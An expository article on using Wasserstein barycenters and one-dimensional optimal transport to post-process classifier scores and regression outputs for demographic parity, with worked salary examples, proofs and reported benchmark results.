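# Wasserstein barycenter post-processing for fair classification and regression, and its limits in one dimension

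## Group score distributions and optimal transport on a line

Wasserstein barycenter post-processing gives a trained predictor's outputs the same distribution in every social group. A predictor turns a person's record into a number, such as an expected salary, an exam grade or the probability of repaying a loan. The method leaves the predictor unchanged and adjusts its outputs, making the smallest average change that gives the groups equal distributions. It is named after the distribution the groups end up sharing, the Wasserstein barycenter, which is a kind of average of distributions. When the predictor has a single output, the method works by ranking people within their own group, because the most efficient way to move mass along a line preserves its order.

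### What demographic parity requires

A predictor's outputs for everyone in a group form a distribution, which usually differs from one group to another, though sometimes only slightly. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) reports motor insurance data in which a man has an 8.94% chance of making a claim in a year and a woman 8.20%. Three models fitted to those data each gave men and women visibly different distributions of predicted risk.

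The groups' scores can also lie far apart, as in an invented example used throughout. A company's model predicts salaries, in thousands. Group A makes up 60% of the people, and its predictions are uniform from 20 to 40, meaning that every salary in that range is equally common. Group B makes up the other 40%, and its predictions are uniform from 10 to 20, so nobody in B has a higher prediction than anybody in A.

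Demographic parity requires the predictor's output to have the same distribution in every group. A group's cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, gives the share F(x) of the group whose output is at most x. Two distributions are the same exactly when their CDFs agree at every x, so Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, define demographic parity as a zero Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between any two groups. The KS distance is the largest gap between two CDFs. In the salary example it is 1, the largest possible value, because at 20 the CDF of B is 1 and the CDF of A is 0.

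Many writers use "demographic parity" for a condition that concerns only the final decisions, which is weaker than the condition on whole distributions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a loan algorithm that should approve applicants from both groups at a similar rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "statistical parity", "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking" as other names for this weaker condition. "Parity of decisions" is a clearer label, and it leaves "demographic parity" free for the condition on whole distributions, which Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) call "strong demographic parity" in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*.

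The two conditions are related through the cutoff that turns a score into a decision. If a bank approves everyone who scores above τ, it approves a share 1 − F(τ) of a group with CDF F. Equal CDFs therefore give equal approval rates at every cutoff. As Jiang and colleagues point out, parity at one cutoff does not guarantee parity at others. Suppose half of one group scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6, while half of a second group scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves half of each group. If it raises the cutoff to 0.7, it approves nobody in the first group but still half of the second.

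The average score in both of these groups is 0.5, so a check on averages would not have caught the problem either. Constraints on averages are a common shortcut. Jiang and colleagues note that developers use them when constraints on the decisions themselves are hard to optimise. Parity at every cutoff, however, is as strong as demographic parity, because the values of 1 − F(τ) for every τ determine the whole CDF.

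### Whether parity is the right aim

The definition of demographic parity does not include the true outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets the common group criteria side by side. Parity of false positive rates compares people whose true outcome was negative, and predictive parity compares how often positive decisions turn out to be right. The formula for parity of decisions contains only the decision and the group, and demographic parity for scores replaces the decision with the score.

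If outcomes really are distributed differently in two groups, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity must be wrong about some people. One of the datasets that Chzhen and colleagues used records crime in US communities on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.35 in the communities with a larger Black share of the population and 0.13 in the rest. When they post-processed a random forest (a standard prediction model built from many decision trees) to bring it close to parity, the KS distance fell from 0.45 to 0.08, but the mean squared error against the recorded outcomes rose from 0.020 to 0.033, a substantial loss of accuracy by that measure.

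How much such a loss should count depends on where the records came from. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of police searches for contraband. Suppose the data record whom the police searched, not who was carrying contraband, and the police searched members of minorities on weaker suspicion. A model that reproduces those records perfectly will have equal error rates and predictive parity, but it will also reproduce the discrimination. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, which is an advantage in this case but a defect when the difference between groups has a legitimate source. Oneto and Chiappa add that a dataset alone may not show which case applies.

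*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also faults demographic parity because it cannot detect proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral variable stands in for the group, or trace where discrimination comes from. There is also a moral objection to the correction itself, which treats two people with the same score differently because they belong to different groups. Charpentier and colleagues illustrate this dispute by contrasting US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun, who held in 1978 that getting beyond racism requires first taking account of race, with John Roberts, who held in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. European law takes a position on sex in insurance, where a 2004 directive requires premiums to be neutral between the sexes.

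Optimal transport identifies the smallest change to the predictions that achieves demographic parity, but it cannot determine whether demographic parity is the right goal.

Fairness methods fall roughly into three groups, following Oneto and Chiappa. Pre-processing alters the training data, in-processing adds a fairness constraint or penalty to training, and post-processing transforms the outputs of a finished model. Post-processing is attractive because it works with any predictor, including one that somebody else built and nobody wants to retrain, but its basic form requires each person's group membership at prediction time.

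### Moving one distribution onto another

The CDF F turns an output into a rank, so a person whose output x has F(x) = 0.3 stands at the 30% mark of the group. Its inverse, the quantile function Q, turns a rank back into an output. Formally, Q(t) is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least t. This definition also covers CDFs that jump or run flat, which have no ordinary inverse. In the salary example, both functions are straight lines.

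| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted salaries (thousands) | uniform, 20 to 40 | uniform, 10 to 20 |
| CDF, within that range | F_A(x) = (x − 20)/20 | F_B(x) = (x − 10)/10 |
| Quantile function, t from 0 to 1 | Q_A(t) = 20 + 20t | Q_B(t) = 10 + 10t |

Below its range each CDF is 0, and above it 1.

Now suppose we have to turn B's distribution into A's. There are many ways to do this, and optimal transport is the theory of finding the best one. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) introduces it with Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of filling a ditch from a pile of sand with the least carrying. A transport map is a rule T that moves the sand at each point x to T(x) and fills the ditch exactly. The optimal transport map is the one with the lowest average cost.

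A map sends everything at x to a single place, so sometimes no map can turn the source distribution into the target. For example, no map works if all the sand lies at 0 and half of it must go to −1 and half to 1. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich proposed looking instead for a coupling, which is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which the x's follow the source distribution and the y's follow the target. A coupling can send half the mass at 0 to −1 and the other half to 1. This matters for prediction because a model that gives many people exactly the same score concentrates mass at that score.

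The Wasserstein distances W1 and W2 measure how far one distribution must move to match another. W1 is the lowest average distance moved over all couplings, and W2 is the square root of the lowest average squared distance. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so under W2 moving one person by 10 counts as much as moving a hundred people by 1. In fairness problems, W1 suits classifier scores, for which it equals the expected number of decisions that change, while W2 suits regression, which already uses squared error.

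### Why the cheapest coupling pairs equal ranks

In general, finding the best coupling is a hard computation. On a line it is only a matter of sorting.

Take two people from B with predicted salaries 12 and 18, and two places to fill in A's distribution, 24 and 36. One can send 12 to 24 and 18 to 36, which keeps the order, or send 12 to 36 and 18 to 24, which crosses the two moves. In squared distance the orderly pairing costs 144 + 324 = 468 and the crossed one 576 + 36 = 612. This is no accident of the numbers. For any x < x′ and y < y′,

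(x − y′)² + (x′ − y)² − (x − y)² − (x′ − y′)² = 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y),

and the right-hand side is positive. Uncrossing two crossed pairs therefore always saves money under the squared cost.

If a matching between two lists of n distinct numbers does not pair the smallest with the smallest, the second with the second and so on, it contains a crossed pair, and uncrossing that pair lowers the total cost. Each swap also reduces the number of crossings, so repeated swapping must stop, and it can only stop at the matching that pairs equal ranks. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves this for every strictly convex cost of the displacement, meaning one that rises ever more steeply with distance.

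W1 uses plain distance as its transport cost, which is convex but not strictly convex. Uncrossing a pair therefore never raises the cost, but it may leave it unchanged. In the example above, the uncrossed pairing moves people by 12 and 18 and the crossed one by 24 and 6, and both total 30. Matching equal ranks is still optimal for W1, but it is not always the only optimal coupling. In the salary example, every coupling has the same cost under W1, because everyone in B has to move up and the total increase is fixed.

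Convexity is essential. If the cost were the square root of the distance, the crossed pairing would have the lower total cost (about 7.3 against 7.7), because one long move and one short move would add up to less than two medium ones.

For distributions with a continuum of values, Chewi and colleagues give an argument for W1 without swapping. For any point t on the line, the share of mass at or below t is F(t) before the move and G(t) after it, so at least |F(t) − G(t)| of the mass has to cross t. Integrating over t gives a lower bound on the average distance moved. The equal-rank coupling never sends mass across the same point in both directions, so it attains this bound, and W1 is therefore the area between the two CDFs.

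### The map and the distances in the salary example

Pairing equal ranks gives the transport map at once. Find the person's rank in the source group, then read off the output that has this rank in the target:

T(x) = Q_target(F_source(x)).

The formula requires the source distribution to have a continuous CDF, because the CDF jumps where a group of people share a score, and those people don't have distinct ranks. Under this condition, the formula gives a map that is optimal for both W1 and W2.

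Someone in B with a predicted salary of 15 is at the group's median, since F_B(15) = 0.5. The map sends them to the median of A, which is Q_A(0.5) = 30. In general, T(x) = Q_A(F_B(x)) = 2x, and the map from A to B halves each prediction. Both maps keep people in the same order within their group, because CDFs and quantile functions preserve order.

The distances follow just as directly. Since the best coupling matches rank t with rank t, the squared W2 distance is the average, over all ranks, of the squared gap between the two quantile functions:

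W2² = ∫₀¹ (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))² dt.

Here the gap is 10 + 10t, so W2² is about 233.3 and W2 about 15.3. W1 is the average gap, which is 15.

Nearly all of the 233.3 comes from the difference in average salary, 30 against 15, which contributes 15² = 225. The remaining 8.3 comes from A's wider spread. Adding 15 to every prediction in B would make the averages equal but leave the 8.3. B would then run from 25 to 35 and A still from 20 to 40, so 20% of A and nobody from B would pass a cutoff of 36.

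*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* explains that, on a line, the formula for W2 reduces to the root-mean-square distance between the two distributions' quantile functions. This makes averaging distributions almost as easy as averaging numbers, and the exact formula for fair regression depends on this property.

### The barycenter as a common target

Moving B onto A's scale produces demographic parity, but it changes only B's predictions and raises the company's predicted wage bill. Moving A onto B's scale has the opposite drawbacks. A target between the two would need smaller moves, but the company would have to choose which one to use.

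For ordinary numbers the answer is familiar. The weighted mean is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the given ones. Agueh and Carlier (2011), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein Space*, carried the idea over to distributions and showed when such an average exists and is unique. Given distributions μ₁, …, μ_k with weights p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1, the Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises

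p₁ W2²(μ₁, ν) + … + p_k W2²(μ_k, ν).

The barycenter also has a W1 version, which uses W1 distances in place of squared W2 distances, much as a median replaces a mean.

In the fairness problem, the μ's are the groups' output distributions and the weights are the groups' shares of the population, which are 0.6 and 0.4 in the salary example. If each group's predictions are moved by its optimal map, the weighted sum is the average squared change in prediction over everyone in both groups.

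## 2019: moving classifier scores to a common distribution

Early fairness methods based on barycenters changed people's features rather than the predictions. *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2019) moved each group's input features to the W2 barycenter of the groups' feature distributions, so that a person's features no longer indicate their group. Any classifier that uses only these features then accepts both groups at the same rate.

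In their 2018 preprint, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues justify this target by bounding how much it can reduce accuracy. Suppose that, within each group, the probability of a positive outcome changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two people's features. Moving the features then raises the best achievable error rate by at most 2√2·K times the square root of the average squared distance moved. The barycenter minimizes this bound. They admit that it is only an upper bound, and so only a guide to choosing a target.

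Features usually have several dimensions, so sorting no longer works and the moves are hard to compute. The preprint instead solves a linear program with one variable for every pair of people from different groups. When the groups differ in size, some people have several destinations. The preprint tests two ways of handling this on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It trains a random forest on five numerical features, then moves the features of 2,500 test cases. Before the move, the forest predicted a high income for women at 0.48 times the rate for men. Sending each person to the average of their destinations gave a ratio of 1.1, because the two groups' features still did not match. Splitting each person into weighted copies, one per destination, gave a ratio of 1, but the error rate rose from 16.8% to 20.5%.

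Computing barycenters of features is still an active research problem, and researchers now use it to compare algorithms. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) used it to test a new method against four based on neural networks. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) found that neural methods tended to preserve accuracy but leave some unfairness, while methods that work directly on the samples tended to remove more unfairness but lose more accuracy.

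A classifier's score is a single number, so sorting is enough to compute the optimal transport map. Correcting the score also leaves the features unchanged, including categorical ones such as occupation, which the preprint's method cannot move.

### Why W1 counts changed decisions

Jiang and colleagues applied optimal transport to the score itself. The score s lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability of a positive outcome, and the institution accepts everyone with s above a cutoff τ. They show in Proposition 1 that if τ is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the W1 distance between two score distributions equals the average gap between their acceptance rates. This distance also equals the expected share of decisions that change when the optimal transport map moves one distribution onto the other.

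The first equality holds because W1 is the area between the two CDFs. At each τ, the height of that area is the gap between the acceptance rates. Scores span an interval of length 1, so the area equals the average gap.

For the second, take a person whose score moves from s to T(s). The decision changes only if the cutoff lands between the two scores, which happens with probability |s − T(s)|. The average of this probability over everyone is the average distance the scores move, and its lowest possible value is W1.

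In the last section's example, where one group has scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, W1 equals the average gap in acceptance rates. Matching equal ranks moves each score by 0.3, so W1 is 0.3. The acceptance rates differ by 0.5 for cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and are equal for all other cutoffs. The average gap over cutoffs from 0 to 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

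The best common target follows almost at once. Let ν be the distribution that all groups are to share. Moving group a there changes at least a share W1(μ_a, ν) of its decisions, and each group's map can be chosen separately. With p_a as the group's share of the population, the smallest share of changed decisions overall is therefore the minimum over ν of

p₁ W1(μ₁, ν) + … + p_k W1(μ_k, ν).

The minimiser is the W1 barycenter.

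### A weighted median at every rank

On a line, W1 is the average gap between quantile functions, so this sum can be minimised one rank at a time. At rank t, the weighted median of the groups' quantiles Q₁(t), …, Q_k(t) has the smallest weighted sum of distances to them. A weighted median has at most half of the weight below it and at most half above. If three groups with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% have median scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the barycenter's median is 0.5.

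Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, prove that these rank-by-rank medians give exactly the W1 barycenters, as do weighted medians of the CDFs at each point. The barycenter is unique unless some of the groups together make up exactly half of the total weight.

With two groups of unequal size, the weighted median is always the larger group's value. The W1 barycenter is therefore the larger group's own distribution, and only the smaller group moves. The triangle inequality gives the same result without any quantiles. For shares of 60% and 40%,

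0.6 W1(A, ν) + 0.4 W1(B, ν) ≥ 0.4 W1(A, B) + 0.2 W1(A, ν),

and the right-hand side is smallest when ν is A itself.

Dividing the salaries in the running example by 40 gives scores that are uniform from 0.5 to 1 in group A and from 0.25 to 0.5 in group B. The W1 distance between the two distributions is 0.375. Moving B's scores to A's distribution changes 37.5% of the decisions about B, or 15% of all decisions. Moving A's scores to B's distribution instead would change 22.5% of all decisions.

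This is an odd rule for a fairness method. The target doesn't depend on which group is worse off, and if B grew from 49% to 51% of the population, it would jump from A's distribution to B's. If the groups were exactly equal in size, any distribution between the two would be optimal. The company could raise B's scores, lower A's or do some of each, and the average number of changed decisions would be the same.

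*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), by Michael Feldman and colleagues, had already used medians of quantiles with equal weights to repair features one at a time. In its invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 and men's 400, and the repair moves both groups to a distribution that averages 475. Moving only the men's scores, to match the women's, would have been just as good by the W1 criterion.

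### Moving only part of the way

An institution may not want to pay for full parity. To study partial corrections, Jiang and colleagues measured disparity by taking the average gap in acceptance rates for each pair of groups and adding up the pairs. By Proposition 1, each term is a W1 distance. The triangle inequality, applied through the barycenter ν, then gives

Σ_{a<b} W1(μ_a, μ_b) ≤ (k − 1) Σ_a W1(μ_a, ν),

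because each of the k groups appears in k − 1 pairs. (Their formula counts every pair twice, which doubles both sides.) They control the right-hand side because it is easier to optimise.

They also say that no other target gives a tighter bound. This is true if the barycenter weights all groups equally, but theirs weights them by population share. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the population and score close to 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The weighted barycenter is then close to 0, and the distances to it add up to about 1.5. A target at 0.5 would reduce the total to about 1.

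For a fixed target, the best partial move follows a shortest path. Suppose a group's distribution lies 0.3 from the barycenter in W1, and the institution will tolerate a remaining distance of 0.1. By the triangle inequality, the distribution must move at least 0.2, so at least 20% of the group's decisions change. It moves exactly 0.2 if and only if the new distribution lies on a shortest path from the old one to the barycenter, at distance 0.1 from the barycenter.

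Under W1, however, there can be many shortest paths. We can move everyone two-thirds of the way, or pick two-thirds of the people at random and move them all the way. Gordaliza and colleagues call the second option Random Repair. Carlier and colleagues note that mixing two distributions in this way also traces a shortest path, so W1 cannot be used to choose between the two options.

Moving everyone part of the way and moving a random share of people all the way can have very different effects, as an example from the preprint shows. Take two equally large groups, one with scores uniform from 1 to 2 and the other from −2 to −1. If everyone moves two-thirds of the way to the W2 barycenter, the groups still do not overlap, and the KS distance is still 1. If a random two-thirds of people move all the way, the KS distance falls to a third, but chance decides which of two identical people gets the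 correction.

On the Adult data, with a logistic regression, Random Repair had to move 30% of people to bring the ratio of acceptance rates to 0.8, a common legal benchmark. Moving everyone instead required going 55% of the way to the common distribution, and the error rate was slightly higher (21.4% against 20.7%).

### The algorithm and its tests

Jiang and colleagues' post-processing algorithm divides each group's scores into 100 quantile bins, finds a person's bin within their own group, and returns the score at the corresponding quantile of the target distribution. This is the transport map from the last section, with ranks rounded to about the nearest percent.

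To compute the target, they divided the interval from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, ran an iterative projection method from the software library POT, and drew samples from the result. According to *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, that method solves a version of the problem with an added entropy term, which favours spread-out couplings. The term makes the answer unique even when the exact barycenter is not, but the answer is approximate. With two groups of unequal size, the larger group's scores may therefore move slightly, although the exact solution would leave them unchanged. Sorting the scores and taking weighted medians would have given the exact target.

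A simpler variant uses the pooled scores of the whole population as the target. In the running example, this would change 18% of decisions instead of 15%.

They also built the idea into training by adding a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression. The penalty is based on the W1 distance between each group's score distribution and the barycenter. One variant leaves group membership out of the features, so the model requires it only during training.

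The tests used four public datasets and logistic regression as the base predictor. Adult has four groups, defined by race and gender, and German credit has two age groups. Bank marketing, where the model predicts who will open a term deposit, has five age groups. Communities and crime has eight groups based on racial composition, and the model predicts whether a community's crime rate is above the 70th percentile. One baseline shifts all of a group's scores by a constant, chosen to equalise acceptance rates at a cutoff of 0.5. Another trains a linear model to have equal acceptance rates at many cutoffs. Each cell below gives the error rate averaged over 100 cutoffs, followed by the disparity summed over pairs of groups.

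| Method | Adult | German credit | Bank marketing | Communities and crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.198 / 0.806 | 0.319 / 0.103 | 0.138 / 0.610 | 0.195 / 7.649 |
| Constant shift per group | 0.289 / 1.058 | 0.333 / 0.045 | 0.181 / 1.057 | 0.441 / 2.679 |
| Equal rates at many cutoffs | 0.207 / 0.203 | 0.307 / 0.021 | 0.105 / 0.184 | 0.275 / 1.628 |
| Post-processing, barycenter | 0.214 / 0.042 | 0.327 / 0.023 | 0.144 / 0.062 | 0.363 / 0.680 |
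| Post-processing, pooled scores | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.320 / 0.025 | 0.141 / 0.063 | 0.335 / 0.822 |
| Penalised regression | 0.208 / 0.044 | 0.311 / 0.003 | 0.151 / 0.050 | 0.315 / 0.039 |

On Adult, post-processing to the barycenter removed about 95% of the disparity and raised the average error by 1.6 percentage points. Averaged over the six pairs of the four groups, the gap fell from about 13 percentage points to less than one. The pooled target did nearly as well. The constant shift increased the disparity, but it was a weak baseline, because even at the cutoff of 0.5, where it was meant to equalise acceptance rates, it only reduced the summed gap from 0.413 to 0.327.

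The fairness gains are clear, but some of the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. On the German credit dataset, the penalised regression and the many-cutoff baseline both had a 30.6% error rate at a cutoff of 0.5 and no gap between the groups, which is what would happen if both gave every applicant the same decision.

On the Communities and Crime dataset, post-processing to the barycenter raised the error rate at that cutoff from 11.6% to 32.1%. The label is defined so that only about 30% of communities count as high-crime, so a model that never predicted high crime would have done about as well as the post-processed one.

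### Regression, causal paths and accuracy

*A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to nonlinear models and to regression, for which it replaced W1 with W2. The increase in error from enforcing parity varied widely between datasets. In a survey of young Americans, the KS distances summed over pairs of groups fell from 1.99 to 0.30, while the mean squared error rose from 1.21 to 1.37. In data on law students, the summed distances fell from 1.75 to 0.20, but the error more than tripled, from 0.059 to 0.211.

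They also transported a model's inputs to remove only part of the influence of group membership. Suppose women apply more often to college departments that admit fewer people. A college might accept the effect of department choice as fair but want to remove any direct effect of gender on admission. Given a causal diagram that marks which paths are unfair, their method corrects only the variables on those paths. On the Adult dataset, this raised the error rate at a cutoff of 0.5 from 18.3% to 20.6%.

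None of this yields the most accurate fair classifier for an institution with one fixed cutoff, such as a bank, because Jiang and colleagues' guarantee is an average over random cutoffs. This averaging doesn't matter if the aim is only to change as few decisions as possible. The exact W1 barycenter takes a weighted median of the groups' CDFs at every point, so it minimizes the number of changed decisions at each cutoff separately.

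However, changed decisions do not all affect accuracy equally. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, the cutoff is 0.5, everyone in A (60% of people) scores 0.51 and everyone in B scores 0.05. The W1 barycenter gives B a score of 0.51 as well, so the bank accepts everyone. This changes 40% of decisions, and nearly all of those changes are mistakes, which adds 36 percentage points to the error rate. Rejecting everyone would change 60% of decisions but add only 1.2 points, because accepting people in A was correct only 51% of the time. Finding the most accurate fair classifier at a fixed cutoff is therefore a different optimisation problem.

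## 2020: the exact formula for regression with one output

In regression, accuracy usually means squared error. By that measure, the fair predictor that changes the original predictions least is also the most accurate fair predictor, provided the original predictions were the best possible. Two teams found this independently in 2020. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet posted the result first, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues followed shortly afterwards.

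Both teams also gave a formula for the optimal predictor. Find a person's rank within their own group, look up the prediction that has this rank in each group, and average these predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population:

g*(x, s) = p₁Q₁(t) + … + p_kQ_k(t), where t = F_s(f(x, s)).

Here f is the regression function, meaning that f(x, s) is the average outcome among people in group s with record x. No predictor has a lower squared error than f. F_s and Q_s are the CDF and the quantile function of its values in group s, and μ_s is their distribution. Among all group-aware predictors that satisfy demographic parity, g* has the lowest squared error, which exceeds the error of f by

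min over ν of p₁W2²(μ₁, ν) + … + p_kW2²(μ_k, ν).

This is the same minimum that defines the W2 barycenter.

A conference reviewer worried that the paper by Chzhen and colleagues only modified the method of Jiang and colleagues. The algorithms are similar, but the 2020 method uses a weighted mean at each rank instead of a weighted median. The guarantees also differ, because the transport cost measured how many decisions changed in the 2019 method and equals the loss of accuracy in the 2020 one.

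### Why no fair predictor can do better

Take any predictor g. Its squared error splits into two parts:

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)².

The cross term vanishes because f is the average outcome for each combination of record and group. Within each combination, f − g is fixed and Y − f averages to zero. The first part is noise that no predictor can remove, so the most accurate fair predictor is the one closest to f.

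Now suppose that g satisfies demographic parity, so its outputs have the same distribution ν in every group. Each person in group s has a pair of numbers, f and g. The f's follow μ_s and the g's follow ν, so the pairs form a coupling, and their average squared difference is at least W2²(μ_s, ν). Adding up the groups by their shares gives

E(f − g)² ≥ p₁W2²(μ₁, ν) + … + p_kW2²(μ_k, ν).

The right-hand side is smallest when ν is the barycenter, and no fair predictor can add less error than that.

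Some predictor attains this bound if every μ_s has a density. The CDF F_s is then continuous, so Q_ν(F_s(·)) is the optimal transport map from μ_s to the barycenter ν. Applying each group's map to f gives every group the distribution ν, so the resulting predictor is fair, and its distance from f equals the bound.

It remains to find the barycenter. On a line, the squared W2 distance is the average squared gap between quantile functions, so the quantity to minimise is

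∫₀¹ [p₁(Q₁(t) − Q_ν(t))² + … + p_k(Q_k(t) − Q_ν(t))²] dt.

At each rank t, the best choice of Q_ν(t) is the weighted mean of the groups' quantiles. This mean never falls as t rises, because no group's quantile does, so it defines a valid quantile function. Substituting that function into the maps gives the formula. The earlier steps carry over to models with several outputs, but this step needs quantile functions, which have no direct counterpart there.

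The formula can also be understood without optimal transport. Ranks are uniform within every group, so a person's rank is independent of their group. Among people at rank t, a share p_s belongs to group s and has the prediction Q_s(t). So g* is the average outcome of everyone at that rank, which makes it the best prediction based only on a person's rank within their group.

### The salary example completed

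Suppose the company's salary model equals the regression function. The barycenter's quantile function is

0.6(20 + 20t) + 0.4(10 + 10t) = 16 + 16t,

so the fair salaries are uniform from 16 to 32. The member of B with a predicted salary of 15 has rank 0.5 and moves to 24, as does the member of A with a predicted salary of 30. Every prediction in A falls by 20% and every prediction in B rises by 60%. B moves further because it is the smaller group and has less weight in the average.

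The average squared change is 37.3 in A and 84 in B, so the added squared error is 0.6 × 37.3 + 0.4 × 84 = 56. For two groups, the added error also equals p₁p₂W2²(μ₁, μ₂), because the weighted variance of two numbers is p₁p₂ times their squared gap, and the average squared gap over ranks is W2². Here that gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 233.3 = 56. With more groups, the added error is the sum of such terms over all pairs.

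The W1 barycenter would move the same member of B to 30 and leave A unchanged. Here is how it compares with some other targets.

| Common distribution | Salary at the median | Average change, up or down | Added squared error | Average salary (24 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 barycenter, uniform from 16 to 32 | 24 | 7.2 | 56 | 24 |
| W1 barycenter, which is A's own distribution | 30 | 6 | 93.3 | 30 |
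| B's own distribution | 15 | 9 | 140 | 15 |
| The same salary for everyone | 24 | 7.7 | 77.3 | 24 |

The W1 solution has the smallest average change, but all of it falls on B, and squared error penalises large changes heavily. Under squared error, predicting 24 for everyone would be better than raising B to A's scale. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann had already proposed the W2 barycenter as a target for scores in *Matching Code and Law* (2017). They argue that squared distance is the right measure when a score loses its usefulness ever faster as it departs from the truth. They also see an advantage in the W2 barycenter not imposing the majority's distribution on everyone else.

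### What the assumptions do

With squared loss, moving a prediction away from the best one increases the expected error by an amount that depends only on the size of the move. Suppose a person's salary will be either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Raising the prediction from 5 to 8 increases the expected squared error by 9, from 25 to 34. If the salary will certainly be 5, the same change also increases it by 9, from 0 to 9. With absolute error, the change adds nothing to the expected error in the first case and 3 in the second, so the distance from the best prediction no longer determines the loss of accuracy. Le Gouic and colleagues note that the proof uses squared loss only to equate these two quantities. Similar results hold if the aim is only to stay close to f by some other measure of distance.

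The accuracy guarantee also requires f itself, which a real model only approximates. When applied to an imperfect model, the formula still gives the fair predictor closest to that model, but not necessarily the most accurate fair predictor. This matters less as the model improves. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a good regression method followed by an estimated map has the best possible worst-case error rate.

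Without densities, predictions within a group can tie. The lower bound still holds, but Le Gouic and colleagues show that reaching it may require a random predictor. Suppose the model predicts 15 for everyone in B, while A's predictions stay uniform from 20 to 40. The barycenter is now uniform from 18 to 30, and no deterministic rule can spread B's single score over that range. The optimal predictor instead gives each member of B a salary drawn at random between 18 and 30, and the added error is 62. If the company won't randomize, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the members of B, they must all get the same salary. Parity then requires that salary for everyone in A too, and the added error is at least 74.

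Finally, the formula requires the group as an input, because a person's rank is computed from their group's CDF. This assumption is easy to miss in the salary example, where the groups' ranges don't overlap and anyone with a prediction below 20 must be in B. If the ranges overlapped, two people with identical records and a prediction of 25 could need different fair salaries because they belong to different groups, but a predictor without access to the group would give them the same one. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) addresses the separate problem of finding the best fair predictor that doesn't use the group.

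### The price, and where it comes from

In the salary example, equalizing the groups' average predictions accounts for 54 of the 56 added to the squared error. Le Gouic and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for any fairness condition that concerns only the groups' output distributions, and equal average predictions are one such condition. Shifting each group's predictions by a constant, to an average of 24, meets this condition with the least added error. Making the distributions identical adds the remaining 2. Exact parity therefore adds little error here once equal averages are required, though it would add more if the groups' spreads differed more.

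Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, trace the price back to a model's coefficients. Their linear models multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the results and add a term for the group itself. They assume that the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, with means, variances and correlations that may differ between groups. The predictions in group s are then Gaussian too, with some mean m_s and standard deviation σ_s. Since Gaussians differ only in these two numbers, the fair predictor simplifies to

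g*(x, s) = m̄ + σ̄(f(x, s) − m_s)/σ_s,

where m̄ and σ̄ are the weighted averages of the groups' means and standard deviations. The price is the variance of the means across groups plus the variance of the standard deviations. (The uniform distributions in the salary example also differ only in mean and spread, which is why the same split gives 54 and 2.)

They call the part due to the standard deviations indirect structural bias, and they split the part due to the means further. Suppose A's average salary exceeds B's by 15, with the group term contributing 5 and A's longer work experience contributing 10. The direct part is 0.24 × 5² = 6 and the indirect part is 0.24 × 10² = 24. Squaring the difference of 15 also produces an interaction of 0.24 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 24, which belongs to neither source alone. Deleting the group term, with the other coefficients unchanged, would reduce the total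 from 56 to 26.

The interaction can also be negative. If experience raised A's average by 20 and the group term lowered it by 5, the total would again be 56, but deleting the group term would increase the total to 98. Removing the sensitive attribute can therefore make a model less fair.

On real data, leaving out race reduced the KS distance from 0.43 to 0.13 for a model predicting law students' grades. In data on crime in US communities, it reduced the distance only from 0.61 to 0.55, so most of the difference there must have come through other features. The correction by Tierny and colleagues reduced the distances to 0.07 and 0.12, respectively. The root mean squared error stayed at 0.37 for the law students but rose from 0.15 to 0.19 for the communities. For more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, grouped by ethnicity, the correction reduced the KS distance from 0.15 to 0.03 with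 almost no increase in error.

Matching means and standard deviations does not equalise distributions of different shapes, so the Gaussian assumption could leave some disparity behind. The assumption seems to have mattered little on the crime data, where Chzhen and colleagues also ended at 0.12 when they applied the full rank-based map to a linear model. I am more cautious about the words "direct" and "indirect", which describe coefficients, not causes. If a developer leaves out a relevant feature that differs between the groups, the group term may absorb its effect, which would change the direct part.

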